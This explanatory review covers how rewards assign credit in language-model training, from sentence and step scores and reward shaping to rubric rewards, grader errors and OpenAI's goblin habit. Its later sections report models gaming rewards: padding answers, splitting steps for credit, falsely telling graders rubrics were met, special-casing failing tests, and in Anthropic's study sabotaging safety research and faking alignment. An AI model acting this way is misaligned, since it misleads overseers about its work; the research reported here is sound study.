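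The table shows win rates for Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, against a reference model, with GPT-4-class models as judges. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult requests, and the length-adjusted figure corrects for the judges' tendency to prefer long answers.

| Unit scored | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.9% | 14.4% | 25.1% |
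| Whole answer | 27.1% | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.9% | 32.8% |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.5% | 34.0% |
| Token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 27.2% |

Scoring segments worked best, but scoring smaller units didn't consistently help. Token scores did worse than whole-answer scores on two of the three measures. Yin and colleagues argue that a token is often only a fragment of a word, so it has too little meaning to judge. On two other models, however, token scores mostly did better than whole-answer scores, and segment scores were still the best.

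The advantage of scoring segments also depended on how the researchers rescaled the scores. They adjusted each score for the segment's position in the answer, because typical scores vary with position. With simpler rescaling or none, the length-adjusted win rate was only 17% to 20%, well below that of the whole-answer reward. When the segment scores came from a reward model trained to score only whole answers, the win rate was even lower, at 14.4%.

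Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) got better results from scoring sentences in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*. As in the toxicity experiment, a sentence's score is how much it changes the score of the text so far. The answer's total score is a weighted sum of these changes, and the reward model learns the weights. If all the weights were equal, the intermediate scores would cancel out, leaving an ordinary whole-answer reward model. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, the sentence-level model beat the whole-answer one by 2.7% on average.

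Qiu and colleagues also tested each reward model in two ways, giving one reward at the end of the answer or one after every sentence. This helps separate the effect of better grading from that of better credit assignment. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval against the model before reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | Reward given | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
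|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Once, at the end | 56.0% | 59.7% |
| Whole answer | After each sentence | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Sentence-level | Once, at the end | 60.3% | 63.4% |
| Sentence-level | After each sentence | 60.3% | 71.5% |

For the smaller model, all of the length-adjusted gain came from the better reward model, and delivering its scores sentence by sentence added nothing. For the larger model, the better reward model added 3.7 percentage points, and sentence-by-sentence delivery added another 8.1. Scoring every token led the smaller model to pad its answers severely, making them almost four times as long as with sentence scores.

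Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, returned to individual tokens but changed what their scores mean. An ordinary reward model learns only from its output at the last token, so its outputs before then are mostly noise. Nikulkov trained the output at every token to predict the final score:

$$r(x, y_{0..k}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{0..k}\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average final score of answers to prompt $x$ that begin with the tokens $y_{0..k}$. To encourage this, Nikulkov added two penalties to the usual training. One is the squared difference between each token's score and the final score, and the other is the squared difference between neighbouring tokens' scores. Squared differences push the model toward predicting an average. If half the answers with a certain opening score 2 and half score 6, the best prediction after that opening is 4.

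The resulting scores are much more informative partway through an answer. Given only the first half of each of two answers, an ordinary reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B predicted the preferred one 51.1% of the time, while the new version did so 84.7% of the time. Accuracy on complete answers hardly changed. When an answer listing Fibonacci numbers had 10 in place of 8, the score fell sharply at the mistake and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed.

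However, the language model trained with this reward model was no better than one trained the ordinary way. An AI judge preferred its answers 33.7% of the time and the ordinary model's 34.3%. But the new reward model could also serve as the second network that PPO needs to estimate expected reward, which reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

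Rewards along the way can also teach the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded it for moving toward the goal, but at first they didn't penalise it for moving away. The program learned to ride in circles, because on each lap it earned reward while approaching the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

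Adding intermediate rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it is safe. Let $\Phi(s)$, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each situation $s$. When the system moves from $s$ to $s'$, the trainer adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem states that adding $F$ never changes which policies are optimal. It also states that no other kind of addition is safe in general, because for any other there is some task in which it makes a worse policy look best.

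The proof of safety rests on cancellation. With $\gamma = 1$, a path through situations $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$ earns

$$\big(\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \cdots + \big(\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_{n-1})\big) = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

When the bonuses along a path are added up, the potentials between the start and the end cancel. If the potential is zero whenever an attempt ends, every path from the same start gets the same total bonus, so the bonus can't favour one path over another. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Riding 30 metres closer would earn 30 points and riding back would lose 30, so a full circle would earn nothing. The original reward added 30 points for the first half of the circle but subtracted nothing for the second half.

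Wu and colleagues' toxicity reward fits the theorem if the potential is the negative of the toxicity of the text written so far, but their rewards for accurate and relevant sentences don't fit it. Each accurate sentence adds 0.5 to an answer's reward and nothing later cancels it, so a model can get more reward by writing more accurate sentences, and only the other rewards discourage this.

The theorem covers only the best possible policy, not what a model learns in limited training. Qiu and colleagues, for example, used the whole-answer reward model to score each sentence by how much it changed the score. These changes should have added up to the whole-answer score minus a constant. Yet the smaller model's answers became less than half as long, and its unadjusted win rate fell from 71.6% to 54.9%. The reward model had never learned to score unfinished answers, so its intermediate scores were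 unreliable. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that for several learning methods, a potential has the same effect as giving the learner initial guesses about the value of each situation, which speed up learning if they are good and slow it down if they are bad.

### Step-level rewards and DeepSeek-R1

For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, a natural unit to score is the reasoning step, and a reward model that scores steps is called a process reward model. DeepSeek tried this while developing R1 and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a learned reward model is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more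 computing power and complicates the training. DeepSeek did find such models useful for choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

Learning step scores from whole-answer labels would avoid the need to label each step, but the results are still weak. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, Nikulkov's method scored 44.9 out of 100. A process reward model trained on labelled steps scored 78.3, although it was nine times as large.

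Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, had more success by using the process reward model only to find the first mistake in a failed solution. Everything before that mistake is the good prefix. Of 3,000 failed solutions from training, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and the good prefix made up 34% of the solution on average.

The researchers also tested whether these prefixes were useful. On 8 of 30 competition problems, a model failed in all of its first 32 attempts but reached the right answer at least once when it continued from its own good prefixes. Some of these successes may reflect the extra attempts, because the model got 32 more from each prefix, or up to 1,024 for a problem.

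In training, every token of a correct solution gets a value of 1. In a failed solution, tokens in the good prefix get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The method averages the values within each solution, averages those results across the group, and subtracts the group's mean from each token's value. Suppose one of four solutions is correct and each of the other three goes wrong 40% of the way through. The correct solution averages 1 and the failed ones average 0.2, so the group's mean is 0.4.

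| Part of the group | Advantage with a final-answer reward | Advantage with prefix credit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +0.75 | +0.6 |
| Failed solutions, before the mistake | −0.25 | +0.1 |
| Failed solutions, from the mistake on | −0.25 | −0.4 |

Both columns leave out the division by the standard deviation. If all four solutions fail at the same point, a final-answer reward gives the model nothing to learn from, but prefix credit still gives +0.3 before the mistake and −0.2 after it. But if three of the four are correct, the good prefix of the fourth gets −0.3. The researchers therefore raised any negative advantage on a good prefix to zero for a model that could already follow instructions well.

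They compared this with two other ways of using step scores. One mixed the average step score into the reward for the final answer, and the other gave a failed solution partial credit for its share of correct steps. Both reduce the step scores to one number for the whole solution. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics tests.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
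| No reinforcement learning | 20.2% | 16.8% | 37.1% |
| Final answer only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Average step score mixed in | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Partial credit for correct steps | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| Prefix credit | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Mixing in step scores gave worse results than ignoring them for all three models, which supports DeepSeek's decision. Prefix credit beat the final-answer reward by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, and each training step took about 10% longer. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to reliability, since whether a step is the first mistake has a definite answer, while a score of 0.6 for a step has no clear meaning.

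DeepSeek's other objections still applied. To define a step, Liu and colleagues told the model to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. In an early version that rewarded the whole good prefix, the model learned to split its reasoning into many tiny steps. This moved text that would have been part of a large wrong step into small correct ones, which earned credit. The credit isn't a difference in potential, because the solution keeps it after going wrong. The researchers reduced the splitting by giving no credit for the last part of the prefix, a stretch as long as the question. They chose that length because it worked best in their tests, but don't expect it to be best everywhere.

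*Know When to Stop* (2026) also points out that prefix credit divides a failed solution into just one good part and one bad part, even though a model may change its answer several times. Prefix credit also ignores correct solutions that go off track and recover, although the detour wastes computing time. The paper instead divides the reasoning wherever the model's intermediate answer changes, so its method applies to both correct and failed solutions and needs no process reward model.

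## Scoring answers against a list of criteria

A trainer can score a whole answer with a rubric, usually one written for that prompt, instead of scoring each sentence separately. OpenAI's rules for refusals were similar, but the same rules applied to every request of a given type. Rubrics suit tasks that have no answer key, such as giving medical advice. Shan and Shao name Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers report using rubric-like criteria in training or in preparing data.

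### Turning a checklist into a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader decides the criterion holds and 0 if not. A negative weight marks something to avoid, so the answer earns those points when the criterion doesn't hold. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

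Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby's fever. A rubric might give a weight of 4 to saying that the baby needs urgent medical care, 3 to explaining how to take a temperature, 2 to advising frequent feeds and −3 to recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. The absolute values of these weights add up to 12.

| Answer | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All three pieces of advice, no aspirin | 4 + 3 + 2 + 3 | 1.00 |
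| All three pieces of advice, plus aspirin | 4 + 3 + 2 + 0 | 0.75 |
| Temperature and feeds only | 0 + 3 + 2 + 3 | 0.67 |
| Urgent care only | 4 + 0 + 0 + 3 | 0.58 |
| Blank | 0 + 0 + 0 + 3 | 0.25 |

The answer that only sends the baby to a doctor scores lower than both the one that recommends aspirin and the one that never mentions a doctor. Different weights would fix the ranking here, but with a longer list, enough minor criteria could again outweigh the vital one.

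Some trainers subtract the weights of negative criteria that hold and divide by the total positive weight, which is 9 here. The rewards become 1, 0.67, 0.56, 0.44 and 0. Their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same, so GRPO gives the same advantages when it divides by the standard deviation.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that a rubric's partial credit is useful early in training. In *DR Tulu* (2025), Shao, Asai and colleagues used rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports. Its average score on four tests rose from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research, which costs about a thousand times as much per question. However, those tests also use rubrics, so they may share the weaknesses of the training reward.

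*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards for training a model on medical questions. One was a rubric score, and the other was a grader's overall preference between the new answer and the original model's. Before training, the model's answers met 22.6% of the rubric's criteria, by weight. This rose to 35.7% with the rubric reward, but only to 27.5% with the preference reward.

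Yet when GPT-5.4 compared the answers without the rubric, it preferred the rubric-trained model's answer to the original model's only 3.1% of the time. The model trained on overall verdicts won 65.4% of its comparisons with the original. That model had an advantage because its training reward was also a comparison with the original model, but this doesn't explain why the rubric-trained model did so badly.

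### Credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues studied two possible causes: mistakes by the grader and gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as reference judges, grading answers with the same rubrics but never supplying the reward.

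On the original model's medical answers, the weak grader agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 83% of criteria and the strong grader on 92%. Every 25 steps during training, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three reference judges rejected.

| Grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
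| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

Before training, the weak grader wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria. The original answers met only about a quarter of the criteria, so wrong credits were already a large share of all credits. Training then reinforced answers for undeserved credits as strongly as for deserved ones.

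The model still improved for a while with the weak grader. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The share of wrong credits also rose by about 25 percentage points when larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained with the weak grader.

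Some of the strong grader's apparent errors may be errors by the reference judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both graders and the judges with medical experts, using a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The strong grader scored 80.2 out of 100, and the weak grader scored 76.3. The three judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and their unanimous verdicts scored 80.5.

The researchers had a language model describe and classify 53,447 wrong credits. One criterion in the rubrics requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The invented answers below show how each type of error could occur with this criterion.

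| Grading error | Share of wrong credits | Answer that the grader might accept |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass (no mention of dilution) |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy (the grader infers the cause) |
| Accepting something related but imprecise | 29.4% | Blood volume increases during pregnancy |

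The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but the types of error occurred in similar proportions. This suggests that these mistakes are common to AI graders rather than specific to one model.

A policy can also learn to tell the grader that it has done well. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the required derivation or explanation. Late in training, 41.2% of groups had full marks for all eight answers, which left the model nothing to learn from the rubric in those groups. To correct for such claims, the researchers had a grader quote supporting text for each criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) checks for undeserved credit by removing the required evidence from an answer and testing whether the grader still gives credit.

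Another option is to stop training before the answers get worse. Calling three frontier judges for every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper signal. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, sample ten answers to each prompt, and calculate how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\big]$$

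The probabilities are averages per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the model learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. With the weak grader, $\Delta$ peaked at about the same time as the reference judges' scores, while the training reward kept rising. In medical runs with three sizes of model, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13% of the best reference score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the peak of the training reward, so the benefit of using $\Delta$ was small.

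### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Even with the strong grader, training on medical questions made the answers worse when judged without the rubric. The reference judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the answers changed.

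| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The decline was smaller on HealthBench questions. The overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and the original model won about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

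The size of the decline also depends on what the judges are told. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions, then retested some of their models with different ones. Under the new instructions, one model's win rate against the original rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. Ryu and colleagues didn't report this second test for the ordinary rubric reward.

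The choice of judge can matter just as much. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two judges who weren't shown a rubric compared a rubric-trained model with the original model. On science questions, one judge preferred the original 1.2% of the time and the other 90.3%. On medical questions, both usually preferred the original (65.7% and 93.6% of the time), so the evidence that answers got worse is stronger in medicine.

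### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused the decline because they mostly rewarded including things. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that asked for something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that asked for something to be absent, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%. (All the weights in this dataset are positive, so a criterion of this second kind might ask that the answer "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria".)

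This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it could be false, misleading or padded. Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a stock sentence advising the user to see a doctor can satisfy many of these criteria.

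The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Among a model's answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false didn't rise, so the extra errors seem to have come from making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric, and they did only one training run for each set-up.

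Ryu and colleagues did change the balance. In one run they raised the weights of the absence criteria, and in another they added two general criteria to every rubric, one for necessary content and one for factual correctness. Neither helped much. They had more success with a reward that combined the rubric score with a score for each sentence:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$R$ is the rubric score and $P$ is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward is low if either is low, so an answer full of padding can't get a high reward by covering more criteria.

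| Reward | Rubric score | Sentences necessary and correct | Wins against original | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric, heavier absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Rubric, two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric and sentence scores | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

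A likely reason for the difference is that an answer can fail a yes/no criterion against padding only once. After that, adding another page brings no further penalty, whereas $P$ falls with every unnecessary sentence. If so, part of the problem is that the penalties were too coarse, and raising their weights wouldn't fix that.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* faults the weighted sum because it lets an answer make up for missing a vital criterion by meeting easy ones. The researchers edited an untrained model's medical answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

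They then trained a small model on the same criteria, combined in different ways. An AI judge assessed the model's answers using separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

| Training | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter limit on answers | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 |
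| One score for the whole list | 36.7 |

In the invented fever example, a trainer could put urgent care and avoiding aspirin in one group worth 7 points, and the other two criteria in a group worth 5. The answer that only recommends urgent care would score 0.58. The answer without a referral and the one with aspirin would both score 0.42, because each fails the 7-point group.

Cutting the answers' length by 42% hardly helped in this experiment, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Grouping the criteria and scoring the list as a whole each recovered less than half of the lost points, so other causes, such as missing criteria, may also have contributed. The weighted sum isn't always harmful, since training with it raised the comparable score by 16 points in writing tasks.

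### Adding criteria during training

A trainer can't foresee every bad habit but can add criteria as habits appear. Shao and colleagues did this when training DR Tulu. Before training, a language model searched the web for each question and wrote a set of criteria that stayed in use throughout. At every training step, the language model read DR Tulu's latest answers and wrote more criteria. Positive criteria rewarded useful content that the existing ones had missed, and negative criteria penalised faults such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate.

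To keep the list short, they removed any added criterion that gave every answer in the group the same score. Such criteria can't affect the advantages, and they include checks for faults that no answer in the group currently has. From the remaining criteria, they kept only those whose scores varied most.

The complete method raised DR Tulu's scores on the four tests by 6.4 to 16.0 points over the same model before reinforcement learning. These gains don't show how much the negative criteria contributed, because the method also used new positive criteria, searches and rewards for citations. In Ryu and colleagues' medical experiment, a related method that added criteria at every step raised the win rate against the original model from 3.1% to only 10.6%, and its answers were still more than three times as long as the original model's.

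New criteria can also get worse if the model being trained writes them. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own rubrics, trained it on them, and repeated the process. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the average score on search tasks had fallen from 51.3 to 22.7 by the fourth round, and the fifth round failed completely. Each round's rubrics came from a model that the previous rubrics had distorted. An early warning was a rise in the share of answers scoring either zero or nearly full marks.

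### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the rubric as it is but ignore a random part of it at each training step. The reward becomes

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k}$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ is in use at that step and 0 if not. All the answers in a GRPO group face the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

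Dropping criteria at random is meant to make narrow tricks less reliable. Suppose one answer is 4 points ahead of its group on a single criterion, and another is 1 point ahead on each of four criteria. If each criterion is dropped half the time, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer leads by either 4 points or none, while the second usually leads by between 1 and 3. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

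They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers on separate tests. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, Claude's score for its medical answers peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising. The table gives Claude's scores for this model.

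| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a better model than continuing with dropout to step 600, especially in science. But finding that point requires a trustworthy signal, such as the stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much as the grader.

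In the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and the trainer drops each one half the time, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the late scores at every model size.

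They also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. Late in training, it scored 27.0% on the medical evaluation, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary rubric. They suggest this method puts the most pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. DR Tulu selects its added criteria in a similar way but also keeps replacing them, which may reduce this risk.

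### How many criteria to use

A longer rubric can cover more of what matters and, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* notes, can average out random grading mistakes. But averaging doesn't remove consistent mistakes, such as a grader's habit of counting a half-met requirement as met.

Mei and colleagues trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with rubrics of different lengths. They tested each version on information-search tasks and on expert questions in subjects such as science.

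| Criteria requested | Search tasks | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| 15–25 | 45.4 | 68.9 |
| 25–30 | 49.4 | 69.9 |
| 40–50 | 50.6 | 69.0 |

The longest rubrics worked best for search tasks and the shortest for expert questions. Mei and colleagues suggest that many criteria encourage a model to gather evidence widely, while a few keep the reward focused on sound reasoning. But the second-shortest rubrics did worst on both kinds of task, so scores don't steadily rise or fall with length. The best length may also depend on the grader. Shan and Shao cite work suggesting that smaller graders need more precise criteria, while larger ones can use broader criteria.

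## Rewards for one category that change behaviour outside it

A reward can also change behaviour that it never scores. The same weights produce all of a model's answers, so an update meant for one kind of prompt can alter the answers to others. Gao and colleagues saw this when they rewarded a model for abstaining on factual questions and it began to abstain on reasoning problems too. Those two behaviours are similar, but in other cases the change would have been hard to predict.

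### The goblin habit

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a conversational style that few people used.

OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's increased use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the two words a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

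After a bigger increase in use of the words with GPT-5.4, a second analysis found that they were most common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style whose instructions called for "playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

The instructions could explain some of this, but the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. Comparing within a task matters because goblins are more common in some tasks, such as writing fairy tales. If those tasks happened to score well, goblins would appear to earn high rewards even if no grader favoured them.

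The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it scored outputs with the creature words higher than outputs for the same problem without them.

The 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how large the difference was, but a small difference can be enough. Suppose a GRPO group has eight equally good answers, and the two that mention a goblin score 0.71 while the other six score 0.70. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes training reinforce the goblin answers as strongly as if they had been right and the others wrong. OpenAI doesn't say which update rule it used, and in a real group other differences in quality would weaken the effect.

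The audit also can't show that the grader favoured the words themselves, because answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in other ways. Training would have made the words more common either way.

Scoring each answer in more detail might not have helped. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The fault only shows up over thousands of answers, and a grader that scores one answer at a time cannot measure how often the model repeats the phrase.

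### From one style to all of them

OpenAI gave this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. To see whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked the creature words during training with and without those instructions, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each case. To illustrate with invented rates, if mentions tripled from 2% to 6% of Nerdy answers, they might also have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06% of other answers. This would happen if training multiplied the probability of the words by about the same factor everywhere. A proportional rise would also explain why other users noticed the goblins even though most appeared in Nerdy answers.

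Reusing the model's outputs then made the habit stronger. Developers often take answers that a model produced during reinforcement learning and use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The reward made goblins more common in the outputs, and fine-tuning on some of those outputs made goblins more common again. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

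OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that personality turned off.

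For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction to counter the effects of a poorly targeted reward. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other animals or creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The rule covers a whole category, and the model has to judge when the exception applies.

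OpenAI's evidence is good but circumstantial. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's output became rarer after OpenAI removed the Nerdy personality, but that change removed the personality's instructions without changing the model's weights, so it doesn't test the reward's effect. A direct test would train the same model with and without the reward, and OpenAI hasn't reported one.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

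The Nerdy reward did favour goblins, though nobody intended it to. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tried to produce an unwanted behaviour without reinforcing any instance of it.

GPT-4o-mini received programming problems along with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to hack, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer for one particular input. With an added instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing the solution, it hacked 28% of the time.

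The researchers then sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and used an AI judge to filter out remaining hacks. They also checked the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They used the remaining 146 honest answers to fine-tune the model in two ways. The model hacked less after training when they kept the instruction to pass the tests in the training prompts, but when they deleted the instruction, it hacked significantly more than it had before training, on new problems of the same kind.

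The likely cause is in the reasoning that the model wrote before its code. In that reasoning, the model mentioned the test cases for half of the honest answers, said it intended to pass them for 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong for 20%. One task was to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to work around the faulty test, then wrote a correct function.

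The label "no hack" correctly described the function's code, but it didn't cover the rest of the output. Fine-tuning makes the entire output more probable, including the passage about working around the test. Because the instruction had been deleted, the model was learning to produce this kind of reasoning without being asked. This is another failure of credit assignment, since training on a successful, accurately labelled solution also reinforced its bad steps.

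Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more if the instruction had been deleted from the training prompts than if it had stayed. A model can sometimes pick up traits from another model's outputs through patterns unrelated to their meaning, which researchers call subliminal learning. This mostly works between copies of the same model, so it probably can't explain the whole result.

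The experiment was small and lacked the best test of the explanation, a run on the code alone without the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. A finer label could cover the reasoning too, but many researchers are wary of that because a model penalised for suspicious thoughts may learn to hide them.

### From cheating on tests to worse things

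In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when training rewards it for hacking tests, a fairly minor offence. They used programming tasks like those Anthropic trains its own models on, with loopholes that let a model pass without solving the problem. In one version of the experiment, the prompt hinted at the loopholes, while in another the model had already been trained on artificial documents that described them.

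After the models learned to hack programming tests, they also misbehaved in unrelated situations. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their trainers' aims, although no reward had scored any of these behaviours. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

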